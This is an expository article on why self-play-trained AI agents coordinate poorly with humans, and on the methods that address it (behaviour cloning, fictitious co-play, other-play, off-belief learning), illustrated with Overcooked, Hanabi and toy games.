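# How AI agents should treat humans they cannot model or coordinate with

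## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

Human-AI coordination is the study of how an agent, a computer program that chooses its own actions, can work alongside a person. An agent might steer a car through a junction, carry plates in a kitchen or negotiate by text message. In each job, its best action depends on what the person does next, and that person is usually a stranger who learned to drive, cook or bargain among other people.

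Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift towards the actions that earned more of it. An agent that has to act with others also needs others to practise with. Practising with people is slow and expensive, so developers often let the agent practise with copies of itself, a method called self-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play as one agent controlling both players during training and improving both strategies together. Self-play has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human.

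Despite that record, self-play mostly doesn't produce good teammates, and two very small games show why.

### A floor and a ceiling

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so one player's mistake hurts everyone. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) includes a tree of moves for each kind of game. In both trees, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

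In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent to score low. The agent works out that going left would allow a damaging reply, so it goes right, where the person's best reply leaves it with a score of 3. The person then mistakenly picks the other reply, and the agent gets 7.

In the common-payoff tree, both players get the same score. They get the best score, 8, if the agent goes left and the person then goes right. So the agent goes left, but the person goes left too, and both get 1, the worst score.

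This result does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Let *u*(*a*, *h*) be the agent's reward when it plays *a* and the person replies *h*. In the competitive game, the agent picks the *a* that maximises the minimum of *u*(*a*, *h*) over the person's replies, so its reward cannot fall below that minimum, which was 3 in the example. In the common-payoff game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner picks the *a* that maximises the *maximum* of *u*(*a*, *h*), so no reply can give it more than the reward it planned for, which was 8. This second calculation ignores how far the reward falls if the person makes a mistake. Self-play does little to correct this, because a fully trained copy doesn't make that mistake.

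Self-play also explores less in cooperative games than in zero-sum ones. In a zero-sum game, each copy keeps earning reward by exploiting weaknesses in the other's play, so training keeps producing new situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that the opposite happens in cooperative games. Once two copies have found a way of working together that earns reward, neither gains by trying another way alone, so training produces fewer and fewer new situations.

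### Conventions that only copies share

The copies often settle on a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both sides use the same one. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid colliding. Self-play will teach one pair to swerve left and another pair to swerve right, more or less by chance. The robots in each pair never collide with each other, but a robot from one pair and a robot from the other crash half the time.

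Hu and colleagues give an even simpler example. Two players each choose one of ten levers, and both earn a point if they choose the same one. A self-play pair soon agrees on a lever and scores 1 every round. Two strangers have no way to tell the levers apart, so they can only pick at random, and they average 0.1.

Researchers measure this failure with cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. If *J*(π₁, π₂) is the average total reward when the first player follows strategy π₁ and the second follows π₂, self-play searches for the pair with the highest *J*. Cross-play then takes π₁ from one training run and π₂ from another and measures *J* again. Treutlein and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, optimal strategies from different runs are interchangeable. In cooperative games, *J* can be far lower in cross-play than in self-play.

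Some conventions are stranger than a choice between left and right. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints about their own. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This worked well between the agents, but no human partner would guess it.

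Two research problems concern agents that must work with strangers, and they differ in what they assume about the stranger. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting. In the strict version, defined by Hu and colleagues, several designers agree on one learning method and train their agents separately, and the agents must then work together without practice. Ad hoc teamwork doesn't assume a shared learning method. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, posed it as a challenge to the field in 2010, using the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. Strangers run to help, but they don't know who has a phone or first aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. A good ad hoc teammate has to work out quickly what the others can do and adapt to them, whoever trained them.

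Working with a person is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination, because the person was not trained with the agent's algorithm. Zero-shot researchers use separately trained agents as a convenient proxy for people who reason independently, but an agent can score well with that proxy while people still find it hopeless to work with.

### The kitchen experiment

To measure how much this hurts performance with actual humans, Carroll and colleagues built a test based on *Overcooked*, a video game about cooks in awkwardly laid-out kitchens. In their version, two cooks share a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving point. Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

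There were five kitchens. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks bump into each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a side that suits some jobs better than others. In Coordination Ring, both cooks travel around a loop, so they should go the same way. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the central counter works better than carrying them around it, though this isn't obvious.

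The researchers recorded pairs of people playing each kitchen and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen after discarding short games and very poor ones. They split each kitchen's games into two halves and trained models on each half to copy the recorded human actions, a method called behaviour cloning. The first half produced the *human model*, a stand-in for people that an agent could train with. The second produced the *human proxy*, which agents did not play with until the test, with one deliberate exception described below. The clones were crude and sometimes walked into an obstacle forever, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action. Most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

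Several kinds of agent then went into the kitchens:

- self-play agents, trained with copies of themselves;
- population agents, trained in groups of three, where mutated copies of the best agent replaced the worst;
- agents trained with the cloned human model as their partner;
- the clone itself, playing the agent's part;
- planners, which computed moves by search instead of learning them.

Agents that started training with a competent human model tended to do little and let it earn the reward. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore started training with self-play and gradually introduced the human model.

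The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the human proxy, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match the plain clone. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the proxy cooks less well than they do and no partner could fully make up the difference. To estimate how much reward was achievable with the proxy, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with it. Self-play agents scored far below that agent. Agents trained with the human model came much closer, though they hadn't trained with the proxy either.

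A human model helps a planner when it is roughly right, but a planner that relies completely on a wrong one can do worse than a planner with none. The researchers could run the planners in only two kitchens. A planner that assumed a perfect partner did badly with the proxy, largely because it assumed optimal movement and the recorded people moved much more slowly. A planner given the proxy's exact behaviour did well. A planner that used the other clone as its model of the proxy got stuck in loops and could score almost nothing.

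Sixty real people, recruited from an online work platform, then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model beat both rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against the population agents), though smaller than with the proxy. In some kitchens, the human-agent teams outscored pairs of humans.

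Carroll and colleagues guess that this was because people adapt and the proxy can't. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one particular route to the serving point, even when a person was standing in it. People worked this out and moved out of the way. The team's score then recovers, but the person has done all the coordinating. The comparison also calls for care because the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and re-ran only the simulations, so the two sets of results come from slightly different agents.

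The human result is also less robust than it first appears. The researchers dropped 41 games before the main analysis. In many of them, the person made no real attempt to cook and instead watched the agent or blocked its path, apparently to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06), but the advantage over population agents remained significant.

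In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran a study with 114 people and again found that agents trained with a model that imitated human players delivered more dishes than self-play agents. Agents trained with varied partners did better still. One participant noticed that some partners moved around people while "others seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

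Overcooked is now the usual test bed for this research. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination. Newer methods have raised scores, but *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still reports generally lower scores for human-AI teams than for AI-AI teams in a study with 40 people. It attributes the difference to how much the participants' experience of the game varied.

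A team score can also make an agent seem better at cooperating than it is. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked agent that could do most of the task by itself. Over repeated games, the people delivered a growing share of the dishes, but the team's total barely changed. Carroll and colleagues raised the same concern about human-AI teams that did well at *Dota* and Capture the Flag, since their success may have come from the AI's individual skill.

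### Unfamiliar kitchens or clashing habits

In trying to explain why self-play agents fail, Carroll and colleagues considered whether the cloned human helped only because its erratic behavior showed the agent a wider range of situations, rather than because it was human. They thought this unlikely, but suggested investigating it by training one agent on many kitchens to see if self-play starts to work.

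In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) let separately trained agents play together and saved every tenth moment of those games. They then continued each agent's self-play from these saved moments. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, but it practised in situations that arise when unfamiliar agents play together. The scores below are averages over ten agents.

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Self-play score, with saved moments | Cross-play score, with saved moments |
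|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failure in these kitchens and incompatible conventions cause little. That looks right for Forced Coordination but seems too strong for Coordination Ring, where clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good and 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain. The test also involved no humans.

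The researchers did show that the two causes can occur separately. In a toy game, one player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so the second player can identify it without any prior agreement. Self-play agents still failed with strangers because they had learned only about the few bulbs their own partner used. The researchers also built kitchens where only one cook can see which recipe to make. Self-play agents invented private signals for these, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one such kitchen they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, who stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Practice from saved moments raised the score with strangers only to −17, because more experience of unusual situations can't teach a newcomer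 what an onion on the counter is supposed to mean.

Jha and colleagues ran roughly the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents on its kitchens by self-play alone. In a test with 80 people, these agents played in two kitchens they had never seen and scored higher than ordinary self-play agents that had trained in those two kitchens. People also rated them the least frustrating partners, and they collided with people less than any other agent tested. However, they scored below the best specialist method, which includes a module for predicting the partner's actions.

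So self-play doesn't inevitably fail, and the narrowness of the original training explains much of the 2019 result. But agents still form conventions under broader training. Zhang and colleagues found that agents in a population trained this way differed in what they did when holding an onion just below the right-hand pot in Counter Circuit. Some preferred to walk left, while others preferred to go up and use the pot. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained across many layouts coped with new layouts but did clearly worse with new partners.

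### Three difficulties

"The agent fails with people" covers three different problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

**The agent cannot predict the person.** Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person standing beside a stack of dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. In this layout, the efficient plan is for the person to turn back for the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but most people would just pick up a dish. An agent that assumes efficiency also heads for a dish, and nobody fills the pot. When the researchers used each kind of agent to predict what their human participants did, self-play and population agents did badly and the clones of human players did decently. Better data or models could in principle reduce this problem.

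**The agent and the person share no convention.** Prediction alone doesn't solve this, because the person may not have settled on what to do yet. Two people meeting in a corridor can both know how corridors work and still step into each other's path. Talking helps. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* recounts earlier experiments with S#, an algorithm for games that the same two players repeat many times. S# cooperated well with people when it could exchange words with them. Without words, it often failed to cooperate with people but still cooperated much more reliably with machines like itself.

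**An agent cannot rely on a person to keep to an agreed plan.** In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with agents built on language models before choosing whether to cooperate. They often reached an agreement, which the people then typically broke. People did this less with agents designed to act fairly than with the other two kinds, though the fair agents occasionally broke their word too. A common-payoff game removes the motive for this, since nobody gains by letting the team down, but people may still get distracted, make mistakes or act out of curiosity. The participants who stood in the agent's way in 2019 could earn the same points as everyone else, and an agent could learn little about them from a model cloned from recordings of people trying to cook.

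### Five answers

An agent facing these difficulties can respond in five ways, and may combine them. It can learn to predict people, from records of their behaviour or from practice with many kinds of partner, and adapt to the person it meets. It can avoid conventions that people do not share, as Hu and colleagues' other-play method is designed to do, and keep to actions that make sense to a stranger. It can keep a caution margin by leaving extra distance or time, or giving up some reward, in case its prediction is wrong. It can defer, letting the person decide what happens through their movement, instruction or judgement. Or it can use influence, choosing an action partly for how the person will respond. Influence becomes exploitation when the agent uses a regularity or weakness in the person's behaviour to gain at their expense.

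## Learning to predict people and adapt to them

Perhaps people are not especially hard to model, and the agents in the kitchen experiments just had the wrong practice. The case for this view starts from a simple reduction, which Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) set out in *Optimal Behavior Prior*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If developers knew the person's policy, π_H, they could treat the person as part of the kitchen, like a pot with unusual timing. The agent would then face an ordinary one-player problem, and reinforcement learning could search for its *best response*, the policy that earns the most with that partner:

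BR(π_H) = argmax over π of *J*(π, π_H)

On this view, the problem of coordinating with humans is only a gap between π_H and the partners the agent practised with, and better data or more varied practice should narrow it.

Some of what people do in these kitchens fits the view well. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people stood still for much of the game and used the two pots about equally. Both habits are easy to describe, but self-play agents handled them poorly because their training partners rarely stood still and strongly preferred one pot.

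### Copying people

The most direct method, used by Carroll and colleagues, is to train a clone to imitate recorded people, freeze it, and then train an agent as its best response. But the recordings cover only the situations that pairs of people get into. An agent in training tries many different actions and reaches situations that no human pair produced, where the clone's behaviour is close to arbitrary. If that behaviour happens to earn reward, the agent learns to depend on it.

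More recordings would help, but they are expensive. Yang, Carroll and Dragan instead changed the clone's starting point. A neural network usually begins with random weights, which here amounts to assuming that people act at random until there is data to the contrary. The researchers first trained an agent by self-play across many kitchens, copied its weights into the human model, and only then trained that model on the recordings. The model had already learned to put onions in pots, so the scarce human data could be used to teach it how people fall short of good play. In tests with simulated people, agents trained against ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, while agents trained against the improved clones did better than both.

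A clone can also serve as an anchor. In human-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent still trains by self-play, but it pays a penalty for straying from human behaviour. It minimises

(1 − λ) · RL loss + λ · KL divergence from the cloned policy

The RL loss falls as the agent earns more reward. The KL divergence measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the clone's. For a single situation, one common form is the sum over actions of π(*a*) · log(π(*a*) / π_clone(*a*)). Training is ordinary self-play when λ = 0 and only copies the clone when λ = 1.

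In the example of the robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision, suppose recorded people swerve right 90% of the time. The RL loss is the same for both conventions, but the penalty is log(1/0.9), about 0.11, for always swerving right and log(1/0.1), about 2.30, for always swerving left. Even a small λ therefore makes the agent choose the human convention. Where one action brings a much higher reward than the other, the reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent need not copy people's mistakes. The penalty applies to both copies, so the agent practises with a partner who also swerves right. The penalty's usefulness still depends on the quality of the recordings, and in situations that nobody recorded, it pulls the agent towards the clone's predictions, which may be wrong.

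### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues used no human data in their method, fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze all the saved versions and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. This training seeks a best response to the whole pool, meaning a policy π that maximises the average of *J*(π, π_i) over the partners π_i.

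Different starting weights lead to different conventions, and partners from different stages of training vary in skill. Freezing the partners also matters, because in ordinary population training all the agents learn at once and can drift towards one shared way of playing. With frozen partners, the new agent has to do all the adapting. Its memory of the game so far lets it adjust once it has seen what its partner does.

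The range of skill in the pool mattered a great deal. With a human proxy, teams delivered 10.6 dishes per game when the pool included all three versions and only 4.7 when it included just the fully trained ones. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Varying the design of the partners' networks as well did not improve results. Deliveries with the proxy rose from 8.4 with 4 trained partners in the pool to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

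In the study with 114 people, each participant played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with agents in random order, and earned ten cents per dish. After every second game, they compared their last two partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more dishes on average than teams with self-play agents, population-trained agents or agents trained against a clone (p < .001 in each case). No other agent did significantly better in any kitchen. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, though its advantage over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047). It moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. It also split its cooking between the two pots slightly more evenly than people did.

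This is the best single piece of evidence for the optimistic view, since an agent that had never trained on human behaviour worked better with people than one trained with a copy of it. But the copy was built from only half the data in five recorded games per kitchen. The result shows that training with a varied pool of artificial partners beats training with a poor copy of human behaviour, and a good copy might do better.

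People may also value something the score doesn't measure. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025), 47 people played with clone-trained agents and another 24 played with fictitious co-play agents. The clone-trained agents generally scored lower but got better ratings on every question. This is weak evidence because no participant played with both, but it fits the narrow preference in the 2021 study.

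The same work found that clone-trained agents scored higher than pool-trained ones in one kitchen, Forced Coordination, and its explanation is convincing. Neither cook can make soup alone there, and a third of the agents in the pool are untrained, so pool-trained agents score almost nothing in a third of their training games and learn almost nothing from them.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also split each agent into two networks. A "manager" picks the next job, such as fetching a dish, and a "worker" carries it out. When paired with people, the split agents outscored the undivided ones by more than 18%, whichever kind of partner they had trained with. People also rated the split agents easier to understand. Some of the gain may come from people predicting the agent more easily.

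### Widening the pool

Two training runs with different random starting weights may well end in the same habits, so several methods produce variety on purpose.

**Rewarding diversity.** Maximum entropy population training averages the action probabilities of all the agents in the pool and rewards them when that average is more spread out. The reward is equally high whether half the pool goes left and half goes right or every agent flips a coin. A related method, TrajeDi, rewards differences between the agents' policies. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compiled published scores for teams of people and agents, which were 119 with fictitious co-play, 98 with maximum entropy training and 87 with TrajeDi. The training budgets differed too much for a fair ranking, but the scores don't suggest that rewarding diversity works better than the random seeds and old checkpoints used in fictitious co-play.

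**Giving partners hidden preferences.** Developers can instead train each partner with its own extra rewards and penalties for particular events. For example, one might earn a little more for handling dishes, and another might lose a little for putting onions on counters. The partners still make soup, but the new agent has to discover each one's preferences through play. This seems to reflect how people vary better than adding noise does. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used 24 such partners, citing earlier work that found they vary more like human teams than other generated populations do.

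**Blocking states.** *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* penalises a partner for coming near a chosen state of the game, so the partner must find another way to do the job. The partner's reward is the ordinary reward minus α · 1/(*d* + ε), where *d* is the distance to the blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Blocking the only way to get a dish would make the partner useless, so the method gradually favours states that the partner can avoid with little loss of reward. The agent never sees the penalties. It trains with both copies of itself and penalised partners. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 69 without the copies and to 38 without the penalised partners.

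The benefit is clearest in a task where four agents must each reach a different one of four goals. The agents can divide the goals in 24 ways, and separately trained teams settle on different ones. State-blocked agents scored 957 in cross-play, nearly as much as in self-play. The next best method, fictitious co-play, scored 236.

**Generating partners.** Any list of partners is finite, so some researchers train a model that can produce new ones. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An encoder network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, *z*, that captures how one player behaved. A decoder network uses *z* and the game so far to predict that player's next action. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the values of *z* close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.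 Developers can then draw a new *z* from that distribution, and the decoder acts as a partner with the style *z* describes. GAMMA, the best-known method of this type, trains its agent with these partners, including some whose styles lie between those in the original games.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jha and colleagues tested cross-environment cooperation, which keeps the single self-play partner and varies the kitchen instead. Training in many kitchens is meant to make the agent learn what the task requires, because in a single kitchen it can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence, such as going to the third square from the left and interacting.

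In the human study, 40 people played in each of two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, and each person played with every kind of agent in random order. The cross-environment agents, new to both kitchens, scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had trained there (p < .001). E3T, the specialist method that beat them, makes a partner's actions partly random during training and teaches the agent to predict them. But people rated the cross-environment agents higher than E3T across seven questions about cooperation, and the difference was significant for a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen.

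Jha and colleagues suggest that the lower score and the better ratings have the same cause. Their agents got out of people's way and went along with what people were doing, even when the person had a poor plan. If so, an agent can adapt well to a person without scoring well, even when both players want the same soup, and developers have to decide whether they are training for adaptation or for score.

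In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero with unfamiliar partners. This is a serious limit on training with varied partners alone, because the furniture in a household robot's home may be moved. In familiar kitchens, the advantage of training in varied environments is less certain. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compared the two methods in cross-play and found that fictitious co-play scored higher in three of four kitchens, including Counter Circuit, by 107 to 52. Those pairings involved no people, and the training lengths differed greatly from those of Jha and colleagues, so the disagreement is unresolved.

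Developers can also vary the partner and the kitchen together. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and kept a growing pool of the agent's earlier versions as partners. For each partner, the system records the kitchens where the team scored worst, and training concentrates on the worst combinations. Similar curricula for competitive games look for high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the actual one. They found that low team score was a better guide in a cooperative game. Such a rule can backfire if the agent can earn almost nothing with some partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports this problem in Forced Coordination, where a similar rule kept choosing those partners.

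### Working out who the partner is

So far, the agent has had to learn for itself how to adjust to each partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows why it may fail to. In the paper's toy game, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons, and the other must guess the number. Each trained pair has its own code. The true number appears after every round, so a newcomer could learn the code over 16 rounds. But as the pool of partners grew, an agent trained as a best response to the whole pool stopped adapting and settled into one fixed compromise, which is easier to learn than many codes and a way to tell them apart.

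Their remedy is to sort the partners into types and train a specialist for each. Two partners count as similar if they score well together compared with how each scores with a copy of itself. During play, prediction networks estimate what the new partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion, and the system hands control to the specialist for the type that fits best. This method did better than a single best response on average across seven kitchens, and in Counter Circuit its advantage grew with the size of the pool.

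*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, a system that keeps revising its guess throughout the game. It groups the styles learned by a generative model into *K* types and trains one agent that takes the type as an input. During play, it repeats four steps:

1. Each type predicts the partner's next action.
2. The partner acts, and each type incurs a loss of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to that action.
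3. The system multiplies each type's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
4. It replaces each weight *w* with (1 − α)*w* + α/*K*, and the agent responds to the type with the largest weight.

The fourth step lets the agent notice when its partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, A and B, with η = 1, and for ten steps A gives probability 0.8 to what the partner does and B gives 0.2. Without the fourth step, A's weight is then about a million times B's. If the partner switches to strategy B, B's weight takes eleven steps to overtake A's. With the fourth step and α = 0.1, B's weight never falls below 0.05 and overtakes A's after two steps. The researchers tested this by swapping the partner halfway through a game. A version without the fourth step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

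A partner may also be out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues limited each agent's view to a small window around itself and trained separate networks to estimate where the hidden partner is and what it will probably do. With twelve unfamiliar artificial partners in an open kitchen, their agent scored 249, against 166 for the best rival. Removing the estimates hurt performance most with the partners that were out of view most often.

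Nearly all of this recent work includes a test with real people.

| Work | Real people | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Scored above fictitious co-play and below E3T; best ratings |
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | 47 and 24 | Scored above clone-trained agents and fictitious co-play |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 119 | Scored above GAMMA and a single best response to the pool |
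| You and colleagues | Yes | Scored above other curriculum methods in new kitchens |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | Highest score in all five kitchens; fewest collisions per dish |
| Yang, Jeong and colleagues | 66 | Scored above GAMMA and a newer generative method |
| Ni and colleagues | None | Tested only with unfamiliar artificial partners |

These results are encouraging, but each method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and every human test used a cooking game. The TALENTS study also had to slow its agents down, because people took three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten.

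### When the person is not in the pool

A pool of artificial partners may not include one that acts like the person the agent meets. A half-trained agent makes different mistakes from a human beginner. If all the partners in the pool are trying to make soup, none of them will act like the participants in the 2019 study who blocked the agent's path to see what would happen.

Researchers who develop these methods largely accept this. Strouse and colleagues note that fictitious co-play needs a known, fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if people approach the task in a way the reward doesn't capture. They add that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool. Yang, Carroll and Dragan argue that agents need human data wherever people's particular mistakes matter. Generating partners doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via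 Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent truly generalises only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

Defenders can reply that the pool can leave out the person as long as it is varied enough that no fixed routine works, so that the agent learns to watch its partner and respond. The fictitious co-play results support this. Agents trained that way had no cloned humans in their pool, yet they did better with the human proxy than agents that had trained with a human clone. This reply is mostly convincing for cooking games, where everyone wants the same thing and the reward is known.

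A mathematical guarantee for the updating rule in TALENTS also supports this reply. Over a game of *T* steps in which the partner changes strategy a limited number of times, the system's total prediction loss exceeds that of the best sequence of known types by an amount that grows roughly with √*T*, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* interprets this to mean that, with a new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows.

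That reading is too generous, because the guarantee covers how accurately the agent predicts its partner, not how well the two do the task. Two partners may act alike 95% of the time and differ only in which way they step when someone is coming towards them, which is what the agent most needs to know. The closest known type may also be a bad match. Since the weights always add up to 1, they show only which type predicts best, not whether any type predicts well. If one type gave a 2% chance to what the person just did and the others gave 1%, the weights shift exactly as they would for 80% and 40%, and the agent responds to the leading type with the same commitment.

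## Avoiding conventions that people do not share

An agent doesn't need as good a model of its partner if it chooses actions that work however the partner interprets them. Someone who wants to show a stranger which of two keys opens a door could tap the right one twice and hope the stranger understands, or could put it in the lock and turn it. Turning the key takes longer, but the stranger can't misunderstand it.

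The main training methods built on this idea change self-play so that private codes stop earning reward. They don't need recordings of people or a pool of varied partners.

### The odd lever

Hu and colleagues explain their method, other-play, with a small change to their lever game. Nine of the ten levers still give 1 point when both players choose the same one, but the tenth gives only 0.9. A self-play pair never settles on the tenth lever, because any of the others gives more. But two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points. If both pick the tenth lever, they match every time and get 0.9.

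Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. Suppose each player picks the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random among the nine. Their average is then

0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

This curve is U-shaped, so it is highest at one end. It equals 0.11 at *q* = 0 and 0.9 at *q* = 1.

To apply this reasoning to other games, Hu and colleagues use symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the odd lever is not, because the rewards differ. Let Φ be the set of all the game's symmetries, and let φ(π) be the policy π after the relabelling φ. Where self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), other-play maximises

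the average over all φ in Φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

In every practice game, each copy of the agent sees the game under its own new random relabelling. Lever 3 for one copy may be lever 7 for the other. The copies therefore can't agree on "lever 3", but both can still find the lever with a reward of 0.9.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer can do no better than to use it too, provided that the agents share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Other-play doesn't consistently break ties between incompatible solutions that are equally good by its own measure. Suppose one of the nine levers now paid 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. It would average 0.9, like the odd lever, but no symmetry swaps the two, so two designers could both use other-play and end up with different levers. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking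 rule and proved that it solves the problem as stated. But the designers would then have to agree on an arbitrary rule, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to make unnecessary. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem needed restating.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which a team builds five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out a colour or number in their partner's hand. The colours are interchangeable, so during training each copy of the agent saw them shuffled differently. Adding other-play to one self-play method raised the average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3. Adding it to a stronger version, in which agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, raised the score from 17.7 to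 22.1.

Shuffling the colours during training does not remove every private code. One agent trained by other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code is as arbitrary as one that depends on a particular colour, but shuffling does not remove it because it works the same way whatever the colours are called.

### Reading earlier moves as if they were random

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, try to stop such codes from forming. They distinguish *grounded* information, which a move shows by itself, from what a convention adds to it. If a Hanabi partner points out a green card, the card is green whatever the partner's reasons were. The further inference that the card is safe to play holds only if both players use green hints that way.

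Off-belief learning allows the agent to use only the grounded part:

1. The designer fixes a reference policy, π₀. The simplest choice is to pick every move at random.
2. In each situation, the agent works out what the hidden facts probably are, *as if* π₀ had chosen all the earlier moves.
3. For each possible action, it estimates the total reward from then on, assuming that everyone will play the new policy, π₁, from this point.
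4. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the estimated reward. When *T* is small, it almost always picks the best action.

The agent therefore assumes that its partner's past moves were random but that its partner will play competently from now on. A player who moves at random hints green just as often when the card is playable as when it isn't, so the hint can't come to mean "playable". The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the literal information in them.

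Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game now known as Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a barrier hides the animal from Bob. Alice can turn on a light bulb that Bob can see, or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can remove the barrier, which loses 5 points, or bail out, which ends the game with 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5 points. They share all the points.

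Self-play pairs soon agree on a code for the light and score 10. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. Two strangers score 10 if they use the same code and −10 if they use opposite codes, so they average 0 if both cases are equally likely. Removing the barrier loses the pair 5 points but lets Bob see the animal and earn 10, so they are sure to score 5.

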